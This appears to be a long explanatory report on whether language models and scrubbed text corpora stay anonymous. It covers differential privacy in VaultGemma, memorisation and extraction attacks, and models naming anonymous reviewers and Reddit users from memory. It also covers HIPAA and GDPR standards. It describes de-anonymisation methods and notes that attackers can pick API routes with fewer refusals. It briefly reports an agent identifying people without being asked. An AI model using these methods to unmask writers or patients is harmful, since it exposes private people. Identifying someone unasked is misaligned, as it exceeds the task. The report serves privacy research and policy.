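Developers achieve differential privacy by capping how much each record can change the model at each training step and adding random noise. If we ignore the tiny δ, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a particular record was in the data by at most e^ε. For an attacker who starts at even odds, ε = 2 limits the odds to 7.4 to 1, or 88 percent certainty. With ε = 8, the value Lukas and colleagues used, the limit is almost 3,000 to 1, which is very weak protection in theory. Their attack still did no better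 than chance, because ε limits the worst possible attack and actual attacks may be much weaker.

Text also has no natural unit to count as one record, as Brown and colleagues pointed out. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends protecting everything a user contributed as one unit, or using a larger unit, whenever possible. If each message counts as a separate record, a model may still memorise a bank account number that appears in many messages. But text collected from the open web has no labels showing which user wrote what, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

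In Brown and colleagues' divorce example, a model could still learn about Alice from what her friends wrote, even if the labels were perfect. Lukas and colleagues similarly note that differential privacy hides who contributed a text but not necessarily whom it is about.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, using a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. The training guarantees ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google made these sequences by joining short documents and splitting long ones, so a sequence may contain several people's posts or only part of one person's.

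Repeated sequences also count as separate records under the guarantee, although Google sampled some documents up to seven times. For a detail that appears in seven sequences, the worst-case ε is 7 × 2 = 14. An attacker's odds could then rise by a factor of about 1.2 million, so the guarantee is almost meaningless for someone whose details appear that often.

The model may protect people better in practice than the guarantee requires. Google took about a million passages from the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and compared its output with the next 50 tokens. Google found no matches, even allowing differences of up to 10 percent, whereas its other Gemma models all reproduced some passages. However, a broad sample like this may contain few of the personal details that recur most often, which the guarantee protects least.

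The privacy came at a large cost in performance, as these benchmark scores show.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 may be unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older design and training method.

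### Plausible details that are false

VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3 1B. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma's average factual accuracy is 43 percent on AI topics and 40 percent on science, compared with 52 and 50 percent for Gemma 3 1B. A training method that makes a model less likely to repeat true facts about a person may therefore also lead it to invent false ones more often.

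A language model can combine real people and events into something that never happened. Hospital tables contain clerical errors, but the files that Sweeney used didn't contain invented patients. In one GPT-2 output that Carlini and colleagues found, a news story about a real 2013 murder named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. In another, GPT-2 repeated the memorised biography of a pornography producer, then described an American fashion model as a pornography actress. Both outputs contained some real training text, but confirming that text would not have shown that the accusations were true.

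Invented details also make linkage less reliable. In the earlier example where an attacker could find only 1 percent of the authors, slightly more than half of the names were wrong. The same attack would do no better on a model's output if only 1 percent of the personal accounts in it were memorised from people an agent could find. Some of the wrongly named people might then appear to have an illness the model made up.

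An attacker can reduce these errors by first selecting passages that the model has probably memorised. Nasr and colleagues found that comparing a model's confidence with the output of a compression program identified such passages with high precision. An attacker can also check a passage by searching the web for it, but this doesn't work for text from private chats or hospital notes, so the most harmful leaks are the hardest to confirm.

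### Following an output to a person

None of these experiments traced an output that didn't name anyone to a real person. Lukas and colleagues suggest that attackers could combine extracted details to identify people, but they studied each detail separately. How often such tracing would succeed depends on how often a model repeats personal text, how often that text contains enough detail to fit only one person, and how often an agent then finds the right name. Researchers have measured some of these rates, but on different models and people, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful answer.

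Researchers could use Wei and colleagues' method of planting text in training data to test whether people can be recovered from a model's outputs. They could ask volunteers to write true accounts of their lives, then remove identifying details and add the accounts to the training data of only one of two otherwise identical models. Some accounts would appear once and others many times. The volunteers would have to include both people who are barely mentioned online and people with public profiles.

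The researchers would then generate text from both models, through ordinary use and deliberate attacks. They would give an agent every passage that reads like a personal account, including the invented ones, and count correct and wrong names per million outputs. The number of volunteers the agent named from the second model's outputs would show how many matches arise by chance or from other sources. Developers of commercial models could run the same test without publishing their training data, because they can check the outputs against it themselves.

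## Can a model name an author from memory alone?

Sweeney needed a voter list to put a name to the governor's hospital record. Someone with an unsigned text and a recent language model may need no outside source. If the model has learned enough about the author from other pages, it can supply the name, even for a text that wasn't in its training data.

The closest parallel in Sweeney's work to a model naming an author from memory is the nurse who remembers which patient came in second that day. The knowledge stored in a model's parameters is much broader than the nurse's, though, because it covers much of the public web rather than one clinic.

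### Identifying authors by style

Scholars have long used writing style to identify authors, a method called stylometry. In the early 1960s the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used it to settle who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers. According to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), the method spread from literary history to courtrooms, and the first warning about its threat to anonymous internet users came in 2000.

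Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested stylometry with 100,000 candidate authors in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*. Arvind Narayanan, who had also worked on the Netflix attack, explains the method in a blog post, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012). A program turned each post in the study into about 1,200 numbers, such as how often the writer used capitals or particular function words, and deliberately ignored the topic. It then compared three posts, treated as unsigned, with the other posts on each blog.

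The program's top guess was right 20 percent of the time. When it answered only in high-confidence cases, it named about 10 percent of the authors, and over 80 percent of its answers were right. Matching one blog to another by the same person was harder, and the top guess was right only about 12 percent of the time.

The researchers had to collect samples of every candidate's writing before the program could compare anything. A language model's developer has in effect already collected such samples in the training text.

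### One text and no search

Desai and colleagues asked models to name the author of a single text from memory and to give reasons and a confidence level. The researchers removed bylines and reviewers' names but kept indirect clues such as self-citations.

The researchers chose texts that were either private or very recent, to make sure the models hadn't memorised the answers. The largest set was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Conference reviewers stay anonymous so that they can criticise papers freely, and the organisers never published who wrote these reviews. Hal Daumé, a co-author of the study who had helped run the conference, did this test himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

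The table shows how often three of the models were right. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on every set. Claude Opus 5.5 is seven weeks older, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the only open-weight model in the test.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 5% |
| Other private reviews, by six people | 398 | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Public reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 6% |
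| New papers on language processing | 120 | 46% | 35% | 8% |
| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 2% |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 5% |

The scoring was slightly generous in places. For papers, naming any one of the co-authors counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, a name with small differences still counted as correct, and treating those names as wrong lowers Fable 5.2's score from 55 to 50 percent.

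The score for public reviews is low partly because chatbots seem to have written many of them. A detector labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5 percent of those and 39 percent of the rest.

People seem to be much worse at this than models. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), researchers and models had to pick who wrote a short scientific text from a few candidates in the same field. The researchers were right 11 percent of the time and the models 42 percent. Choosing from a few names is easier than the task Desai and colleagues set.

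For Reddit, a correct answer was a username, so an attacker would still have to connect the account to a person's name, which agents with web search can sometimes do. The comments were also unusually easy to attribute in some ways, since all had at least 200 words and most came from technical or academic forums. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79 percent of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13 percent in one about anthropology.

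### What a confident answer is worth

Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25 percent for a quarter of the public texts, and 87 percent of those answers were correct. An attacker who kept only these answers would have 87 percent precision and about 22 percent recall (0.25 × 0.87). The model's stated confidence was generally too low, averaging 17 percent while 27 percent of its answers were correct. It gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80 percent or more in only 0.3 percent of cases.

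As with agents that search the web, precision would probably be lower for documents drawn at random from a corpus. In this test, the model gave a wrong name with at least 25 percent confidence in about 3.4 percent of its answers. If that rate stayed the same in a corpus where the model could name only 1 percent of the authors, an attacker would get at most 100 correct names and about 340 wrong ones per 10,000 texts. The error rate might well fall if the model is less confident about writers it doesn't know, but nobody has measured it on such a sample.

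A confident answer also can't prove who wrote something, because a model can forge a style it recognises. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum of each of 565 Reddit users and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. For 45 percent of the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, Opus 5.5 attributed at least one of the forgeries to the real user.

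### Exposure in training

Desai and colleagues think models are best at naming people whose writing appeared often in their training data. Their Reddit results fit this explanation.

| User's posts and comments in the forum over a year | Comments tested | Account named by Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

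The researchers couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they also asked each model to rate from 0 to 3 how familiar it was with a name, without showing it any text. Among the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the author in 76 percent of those by people it rated 3 and in none of those by people it rated 0.

One model's familiarity ratings also predicted how often another model could name the author. Opus 5.5 named the author for 56 percent of the stories by writers whom Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated as familiar, but for only 1 percent of the others. This suggests that the ratings reflect how prominent the writers are on the web and not just a quirk of one model.

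The researchers could check this more directly with Dolma, because anyone can search it. They counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared in it near the name of a machine learning conference. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with the share of the reviewer's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were weaker for the reviewer's number of published papers (0.13) and number of citations (0.11).

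*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to name a passage's author. In every model, accuracy rose with the author's fame, as measured by Google search results. The relationship was strongest in the most accurate models.

All of this evidence is correlational. People who publish a lot are often senior and known for a particular specialism, which could make their reviews easier to recognise regardless of how much of their writing the model was trained on. The Dolma count measures mentions of a name, including those in other people's citations as well as in signed writing. Dolma may also differ considerably from Fable 5.2's training data. A correlation of 0.31 leaves most of the variation between reviewers unexplained.

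Well-known people may also score highly because models guess their names more often. A model that names the most famous researcher in a field whenever its confidence is low will get that researcher's reviews right and everyone else's wrong.

The zero for unfamiliar reviewers is easier to explain, since a model is very unlikely to produce a name it never learned. To find out whether more signed writing makes a known person easier to name, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models and include that person's writing in the training data of only one.

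### Topic and style

A model might name a paper's author because it knows who works on the topic, without recognising the writing. Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 recent papers that a detector had labelled as human-written. Opus 5.5 gave two names for each paper, and the researchers counted the answer correct if either person was a co-author.

| What Opus 5.5 received | Question | Papers with a correct name |
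|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

The model could name an author from the title and abstract alone for just over half of the papers, so knowledge of the field explains much of its success. With the full text, it named an author for eight more. Style may account for some of these, but the full text also contains details of the methods and citations to earlier work, and the question had changed. With only 34 papers, the exact percentages are uncertain.

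Knowing the topic helped much less with reviews, because many people could have reviewed any given paper. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2 percent of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, compared with 28 percent from the review itself.

Some reviews contain details that make their writers easy to identify. Fable 5.2 named 80 percent of reviewers who cited their own work and 17 percent of the others, but only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contained a self-citation. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* mentioned being "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 combined this with British spelling, slightly non-native phrasing and a specialised argument about economic growth, and named the right person. The self-description and the argument form a quasi-identifier of the kind Sweeney described, while the spelling and phrasing are matters of style.

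Facts alone can be enough for a model to identify a well-known person. AgentDoxx used interviews written by a language model, so the text couldn't reveal anyone's own style. Models without web search still identified 15 to 28 percent of the people.

Style seems to matter more in an informal test by the journalist Kelsey Piper. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, she reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also named her from a school progress report, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. The examples come from one writer, who chose them herself, and some contain clues to her interests. But she had never published in some of these genres.

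Asking a model how it knew an author's name may not show whether it relied on memory alone. Piper found that the reasons models gave were often nonsense and suspects that the models made them up afterwards. Desai and colleagues checked factual claims in other models' explanations of the ICML reviews and found evidence for 96 percent of those claims. They were mostly true, but weren't necessarily what led the models to the names.

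### Paraphrasing and refusals

Desai and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence by asking Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less recognisable without changing the content. They then gave the rewritten texts to Opus 5.5. The figures for the rewritten texts are averages of two attempts.

| Texts | Named before rewriting | Named after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41% | 16% |
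| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Public reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting protected the private reviews best, although only six people had written them. It barely helped with papers, whose topic and findings have to stay the same. It also did little for well-known writers. Among 34 stories by authors it rated as very familiar, Opus 5.5 attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers didn't test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts, but it would probably have named more of the authors.

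The models rarely refused to answer through the API, which programs use to send requests to a model. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on fewer than 2 percent of texts. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. A blunter prompt that only asked which Reddit user wrote the comment led to refusals for 443 of 500 comments through Claude Code and 77 through the API. Developers can therefore make refusals much more common, but an attacker can choose the route with fewer refusals.

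Refusals also vary between releases. In *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several users report that Opus 4.7 named authors but that Opus 4.8 refused or failed when given similar prompts. One user got both a success and a failure from Opus 4.8. Some suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, while others thought the newer model was worse at the task.

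Restrictions by commercial developers could do more to prevent identification from memory than identification by agents that search the web. Open-weight models were among the best attackers in AgentDoxx, but the open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested from memory named few people. A stronger open-weight model would remove this advantage of the restrictions.

### Removing a name from one document

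Suppose a doctor writes a medical blog under her own name and complains about her hospital in an unsigned forum post. A developer scrubs the post thoroughly but leaves the blog in the corpus because it is public and signed. A model trained on the corpus can learn from the blog what she works on and how she writes. Anyone who has the scrubbed post can then ask the model who wrote it.

Removing the name from the post does little to hide her identity in this case, because the blog links her name to her writing. Scrubbing the post more thoroughly might remove the facts that identify her, but it would leave much of her style. Even if the developer also removed her name from the blog, an attacker could use another company's model that was trained on the signed version.

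A model's ability to name authors from memory is a risk to writers more than to the people they describe. Desai and colleagues asked only who wrote each text. A model might identify the doctor who wrote a discharge letter without being able to identify the patient. Knowing the doctor would give someone one more detail for finding the patient, but they would still need another source.

### Writers the models do not know

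Models almost never named people who had little public writing. Fable 5.2 answered the Reddit question five times for each comment. For the 39 users it rated most familiar, it was right all five times on 93 percent of comments. For users it rated completely unfamiliar, the figure was 0.4 percent.

The divide is similar for fiction. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed all 34 stories by authors whose books had at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only three of 71 by authors with no profile there. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of those 71.

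Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names. Claude named none of these friends, but it did name other people in the same social circle, including Piper. She suspects that friends pick up each other's writing habits. A wrong answer may therefore name a better-known person who writes similarly.

Barth-Jones's objection to voter lists therefore also applies to a model's parametric knowledge, which is a very incomplete population register. Most people who have posted a few times about an illness or a divorce are probably missing from it. Even among the Reddit users in the study, Fable 5.2 named only 26 percent at least once.

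How well a model can name an author from memory depends on the model and how much computing an attacker pays for. On 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8 percent with little reasoning to 44 percent with the most. On completely unfamiliar accounts, it got none right except at the highest reasoning setting, where its accuracy was 8 percent. In the LessWrong post, a writer who claims only "an incredibly minor Internet presence" says Opus 4.7 could sometimes name them.

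The Reddit test also excluded comments with sensitive disclosures, so it provides little evidence about the posts where anonymity matters most. Someone who describes an illness from a new account may write differently there than under their own name, or may have signed writing elsewhere that reveals their identity. Nobody has measured how often a model can name such a person from one post.

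## What the law counts as anonymous

People who want to share text usually have to decide whether it is anonymous before anyone has measured how many people an attacker could name from it. US health privacy law and European data protection law both accept a small chance of re-identification, but they differ on whose ability to identify people counts and how to judge that chance.

Part of the dispute over Sweeney's precedent is about this standard. In the HHS test on hospital records, two of the 20 matches were correct. Those two are enough to fail the file under Ohm's standard of perfect anonymity, but the 18 wrong matches matter more under Barth-Jones's. The two sides could therefore agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether the file was anonymous. Those who think free text is a different problem would add that either standard is hard to apply to prose, because nobody can calculate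 the chance of a match.

### Safe Harbor and what a hospital knows

The privacy rule issued under HIPAA, a 1996 US law, restricts how hospitals, doctors and insurers use patient records. The restrictions end once they de-identify the records, so "de-identified" has roughly the same legal effect in the US as "anonymous" has in Europe. The rule allows two methods of de-identification.

The first is Safe Harbor. The data holder must remove 18 types of identifier that relate to patients or to their relatives, employers and household members:

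- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
- dates more specific than a year, and exact ages over 89;
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers;
- fingerprints and similar biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs;
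- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The limits on places and dates break up the combination that Sweeney used to find Weld. The other items are mostly direct identifiers.

HHS applies the list of identifiers to free text as well as labelled fields, but acknowledges that they are harder to recognise in prose. For example, software may be unable to tell whether "5/97" is a date or a ratio. Doctors' names can stay, although they may suggest where a patient went for treatment and for what condition.

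Sweeney's history of the girl who set fire to her home at three contains none of the first 17 identifiers, since Safe Harbor allows ages under 90. Only the last item on the list, which includes unique identifying characteristics, might cover it. HHS gives the occupation "current president of a state university" as an example of such a characteristic, so the note about the ambassador with Hodgkin's disease would probably fail Safe Harbor. It is much less clear whether a sequence of events like the girl's counts as a characteristic.

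Safe Harbor's second condition is that the data holder must not have actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. According to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*, this means clear and direct knowledge. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, this condition determines how much else a hospital must remove from free text. One of HHS's examples is a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once. If the hospital knows that the press reported the birth, it can't treat the record as de-identified just because it removed the name.

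HHS says that knowing about studies that show how to identify people doesn't by itself give a hospital actual knowledge that anyone would use those methods on its data. It reasons that Safe Harbor should remain simple and that hospitals shouldn't have to assume every recipient has a researcher's skills.

Language models weaken that reasoning because a recipient no longer needs those skills. The AgentDoxx tests showed that masking names, places and dates can fail badly when a good source of names exists. A hospital that has read the study could still rely on Safe Harbor.

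The condition also gives hospitals a reason not to test whether patients can be identified from scrubbed notes. Suppose a hospital runs an agent on its scrubbed notes and the agent correctly names 12 patients. The hospital now has actual knowledge that those 12 can be identified and must remove more from their notes. If it had never run the test, it could have released the same notes unchanged.

### When an expert decides

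The second route, expert determination, relies on the judgment of someone with suitable statistical training rather than a fixed list. The expert must conclude that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient using the data and other reasonably available information. JD Supra describes the process as applying methods to reduce the risk, assessing the remaining risk, and documenting the reasons for the conclusion.

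HIPAA's expert determination method suits free text better in principle than Safe Harbor, because the expert can consider identifying details such as a house fire or a rare job. HHS sets no numerical threshold for the "very small" risk of re-identification that the method allows, and some experts issue determinations that expire, because technology and the available outside data change.

An expert assessing a table can count how many records share each combination of details. For text, the best substitute is probably to try to identify the patients in a sample of notes. If an agent tries 1,000 randomly chosen notes and names nobody correctly, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, it would name the right patient for 870,000 notes in a collection as large as the 290 million used for GatorTron. To rule out many identifications, the expert would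 need a much larger test, or a reason to think that the people receiving the notes won't try to identify patients.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a data holder must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The regulation's explanatory text lists cost, time, available technology and technological developments as factors in judging which means are reasonably likely to be used.

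The Court of Justice has held that a means of identification isn't reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the two reasons the Court has accepted: the law prohibits identification, or identification is impossible in practice, for example because it would take a disproportionate effort in "time, cost and labour". Data can therefore count as anonymous even when a match is technically possible.

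The question is harder when one organisation can identify people and another can't. This often happens with pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key. The Court of Justice of the EU answered this question in September 2025 in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments on whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which didn't have the key to the codes. Some commenters complained that the SRB hadn't told them it would share their comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

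The Court made three points that matter for text:

1. The comments were personal opinions, so they necessarily related to the people who wrote them.
2. Coded comments aren't automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that the answer depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the writers.
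3. The SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on its own position when it collected the comments. It had the key, so it owed them that information whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) calls this a relative approach to data protection law. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* discusses what it could mean for AI training and contrasts it with the earlier assumption that such data is personal whenever anyone has the key.

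For a scrubbed corpus, though, access to a key may be the wrong test of anonymity. Deloitte couldn't reverse the codes, but a developer with scrubbed forum posts doesn't need a key if an agent can match the posts to people's public writing. The developer of a capable language model would find it particularly hard to argue that it lacks the means, and most other companies can rent similar means for a few dollars per person.

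### When a trained model is anonymous

A developer might delete its corpus after training and argue that the model contains only numbers. Hamburg's data protection authority argued similarly in July 2024 that storing a large language model does not in itself mean storing personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, was less receptive to this argument in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish authority's request.

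The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't anonymous in every case. To count as anonymous, it must pass two tests, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

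Authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They can look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether the training limited memorisation, and how well the model withstood known attacks. These attacks include attempts to make it repeat training text and to find out whether a particular person was in the data. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only a company's own employees can use.

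As evidence that a model is anonymous, a developer could offer a test like Google's search for reproduced passages in VaultGemma's output. But a model can reveal personal data without copying a passage. If it names the writer of an unsigned review without looking anything up, it has retained something about that person. A developer would have a weak case for calling a model anonymous if it often did this, even if it had retained nothing about most of the people in its training data.

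If a model isn't anonymous, data protection law can apply to the model itself as well as to the corpus. The Board also considered a developer that unlawfully used personal data to train a model that is itself anonymous. If later use of that model involves no personal data, the earlier violation shouldn't make that use unlawful.

### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, two months after *EDPS v SRB*, the European Commission proposed writing a relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules. Information would not be personal for an organisation that lacked means reasonably likely to identify the person. If that organisation passed the information to someone who had such means, the information would become personal only for the recipient.

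This could have let a company prepare and share a scrubbed training corpus outside the GDPR, even if some recipients could identify the writers. Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Commission wanted to make it easier for AI companies to train on potentially sensitive data without asking users.

In a joint opinion that February, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. The EDPS argued that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the definition in a draft the same month, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. EDRi, a digital rights network, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

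The member states then argued about pseudonymised data separately. In a June draft, the Council of the EU proposed that if data becomes personal because a recipient can identify people, it should count as personal for the sender too. The Commission's rule was the opposite. The Council also wanted the EDPB to issue an opinion on which techniques make people unidentifiable. By September, the text had moved closer to the Commission's. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reports that a new draft kept the general definition but treated pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that cannot identify anyone.

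On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its negotiating position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament must agree its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027, before the two can negotiate a final law. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, opposes changing the definition. The existing definition therefore remains in force and is likely to survive, but the rules on pseudonymised data could still change how much it covers in practice.

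### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A New York court handled this question for real text in a copyright case. *The New York Times* and other news organisations allege that OpenAI used their articles to train ChatGPT, which sometimes reproduces them. They wanted a sample of users' conversations as evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the sample as 20 million random conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business and education customers.

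OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work. It argued that producing the rest would invade users' privacy, and that a complete conversation exposes more than a single question and answer. The news organisations replied that OpenAI was already removing identifying details and that a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and how they may use it, addressed the remaining risk.

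On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. Law360 reports that Wang found that existing court orders and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" of the conversations adequately protected users. OpenAI (2025) filed a formal objection on 24 November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused to reconsider in early December, again relying on both de-identification and the protective order.

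District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). He rejected both the privacy objection and OpenAI's proposal for a narrower search, and called the rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

Critics thought the judges had misunderstood de-identification. The opinion piece *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* called both protections "nonsense" and argued that someone could easily link large parts of almost any supposedly anonymised dataset to individuals. That claim goes further than the evidence supports. Li, Yu and Hirschberg found personal disclosures in the opening message of only 0.4 percent of the chatbot conversations they searched. At that rate, about 83,000 of the 20 million conversations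 would contain them. Because the sample is random, it should also contain few conversations from most users, whereas Ko and colleagues' agent found a name using 30 conversations from one small group.

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR decided the dispute, but the conversations make a useful test of both:

- **Safe Harbor:** A conversation would pass if OpenAI had removed the 18 identifiers and had no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone. A user's account of an unusual accident could remain.
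- **Expert determination:** The anticipated recipients are lawyers and their experts under a court order. An expert could take this into account, and might accept the risk for them but not for a public release.
- **The European test:** For OpenAI, the conversations remain personal data as long as it can connect them to accounts. For the lawyers, much depends on whether the protective order makes an attempt at identification unlikely enough.

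Cost alone would not protect the 83,000 conversations, because an attacker could try all of them for under $42,000 at the 50 cents or less that Li paid per interview. But if an agent could find only 1 percent of those users, slightly more than half of the names it gave would be wrong at the error rates used earlier. Those rates come from much longer profiles, so the real results would probably be worse. The legal tests are unclear about how much weight to give an attacker's uncertainty over which names are right.

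The judges' reasoning supports controlled access better than it supports the claim that the conversations are anonymous. It would not justify posting the same files online.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations in the wider case asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could search its data for their work. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle some or all of the claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

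### If a match costs a dollar

Cheaper matching affects the legal tests differently.

| Test | What the answer depends on | Effect of cheaper matching |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | A fixed list and the data holder's actual knowledge | None, unless the holder learns that someone could identify a particular patient |
| Expert determination | The risk from anticipated recipients and reasonably available information | Raises the risk and may make older determinations out of date |
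| European test for data | Effort, technology and legal prohibitions | Weakens the argument that identification takes too much effort |
| Opinion 28/2024 | The likelihood of getting personal data out of a model | Makes more attacks realistic, so the developer has more to test |

The European test responds most directly to advances in re-identification, which makes its results unstable. A file that was anonymous when its owner published it may become personal data when a better AI agent is released, even though the file itself hasn't changed. Safe Harbor's results are more stable only because the rule doesn't take such advances into account.

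When identifying someone takes little effort, the European test depends more on whether the law prohibits it. The Commission's text cites as an example the EU's health data law, which bans people who receive data under it from re-identifying patients. Such a ban helps deter vetted researchers who could lose their access or their jobs, but it does little to stop someone who downloads a public corpus anonymously. An analyst's agent may also identify a person without being asked, as Ko and colleagues found, so a ban works better if the organisation instructs its agents to protect privacy and checks what they do.

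Some people would control access to data and its use instead of relying on anonymity. HIPAA already has a version of this approach. A hospital may share a "limited data set", which can include full birth dates and ZIP codes, for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. The law still treats the data as protected health information, so the rule doesn't assume that Sweeney's attack would fail. Safe Harbor requires no such agreement, although a hospital can ask for one.

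The Council's June draft takes a similar approach to AI training. It allows leftover sensitive data, such as health information, in a corpus or model only if the developer has tried to keep it out. The developer must remove any that it finds. If removal would mean rebuilding the model, the developer must instead stop the data from reaching outputs or third parties. These duties apply whether or not the corpus counts as anonymous.

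These controls require someone who can grant, monitor and withdraw access. A hospital can do this for notes in a secure system, and a company can do it for a model that people use through its servers. The developers of Dolma can't do it for copies that others have already downloaded, and neither can the developer of an open-weight model.
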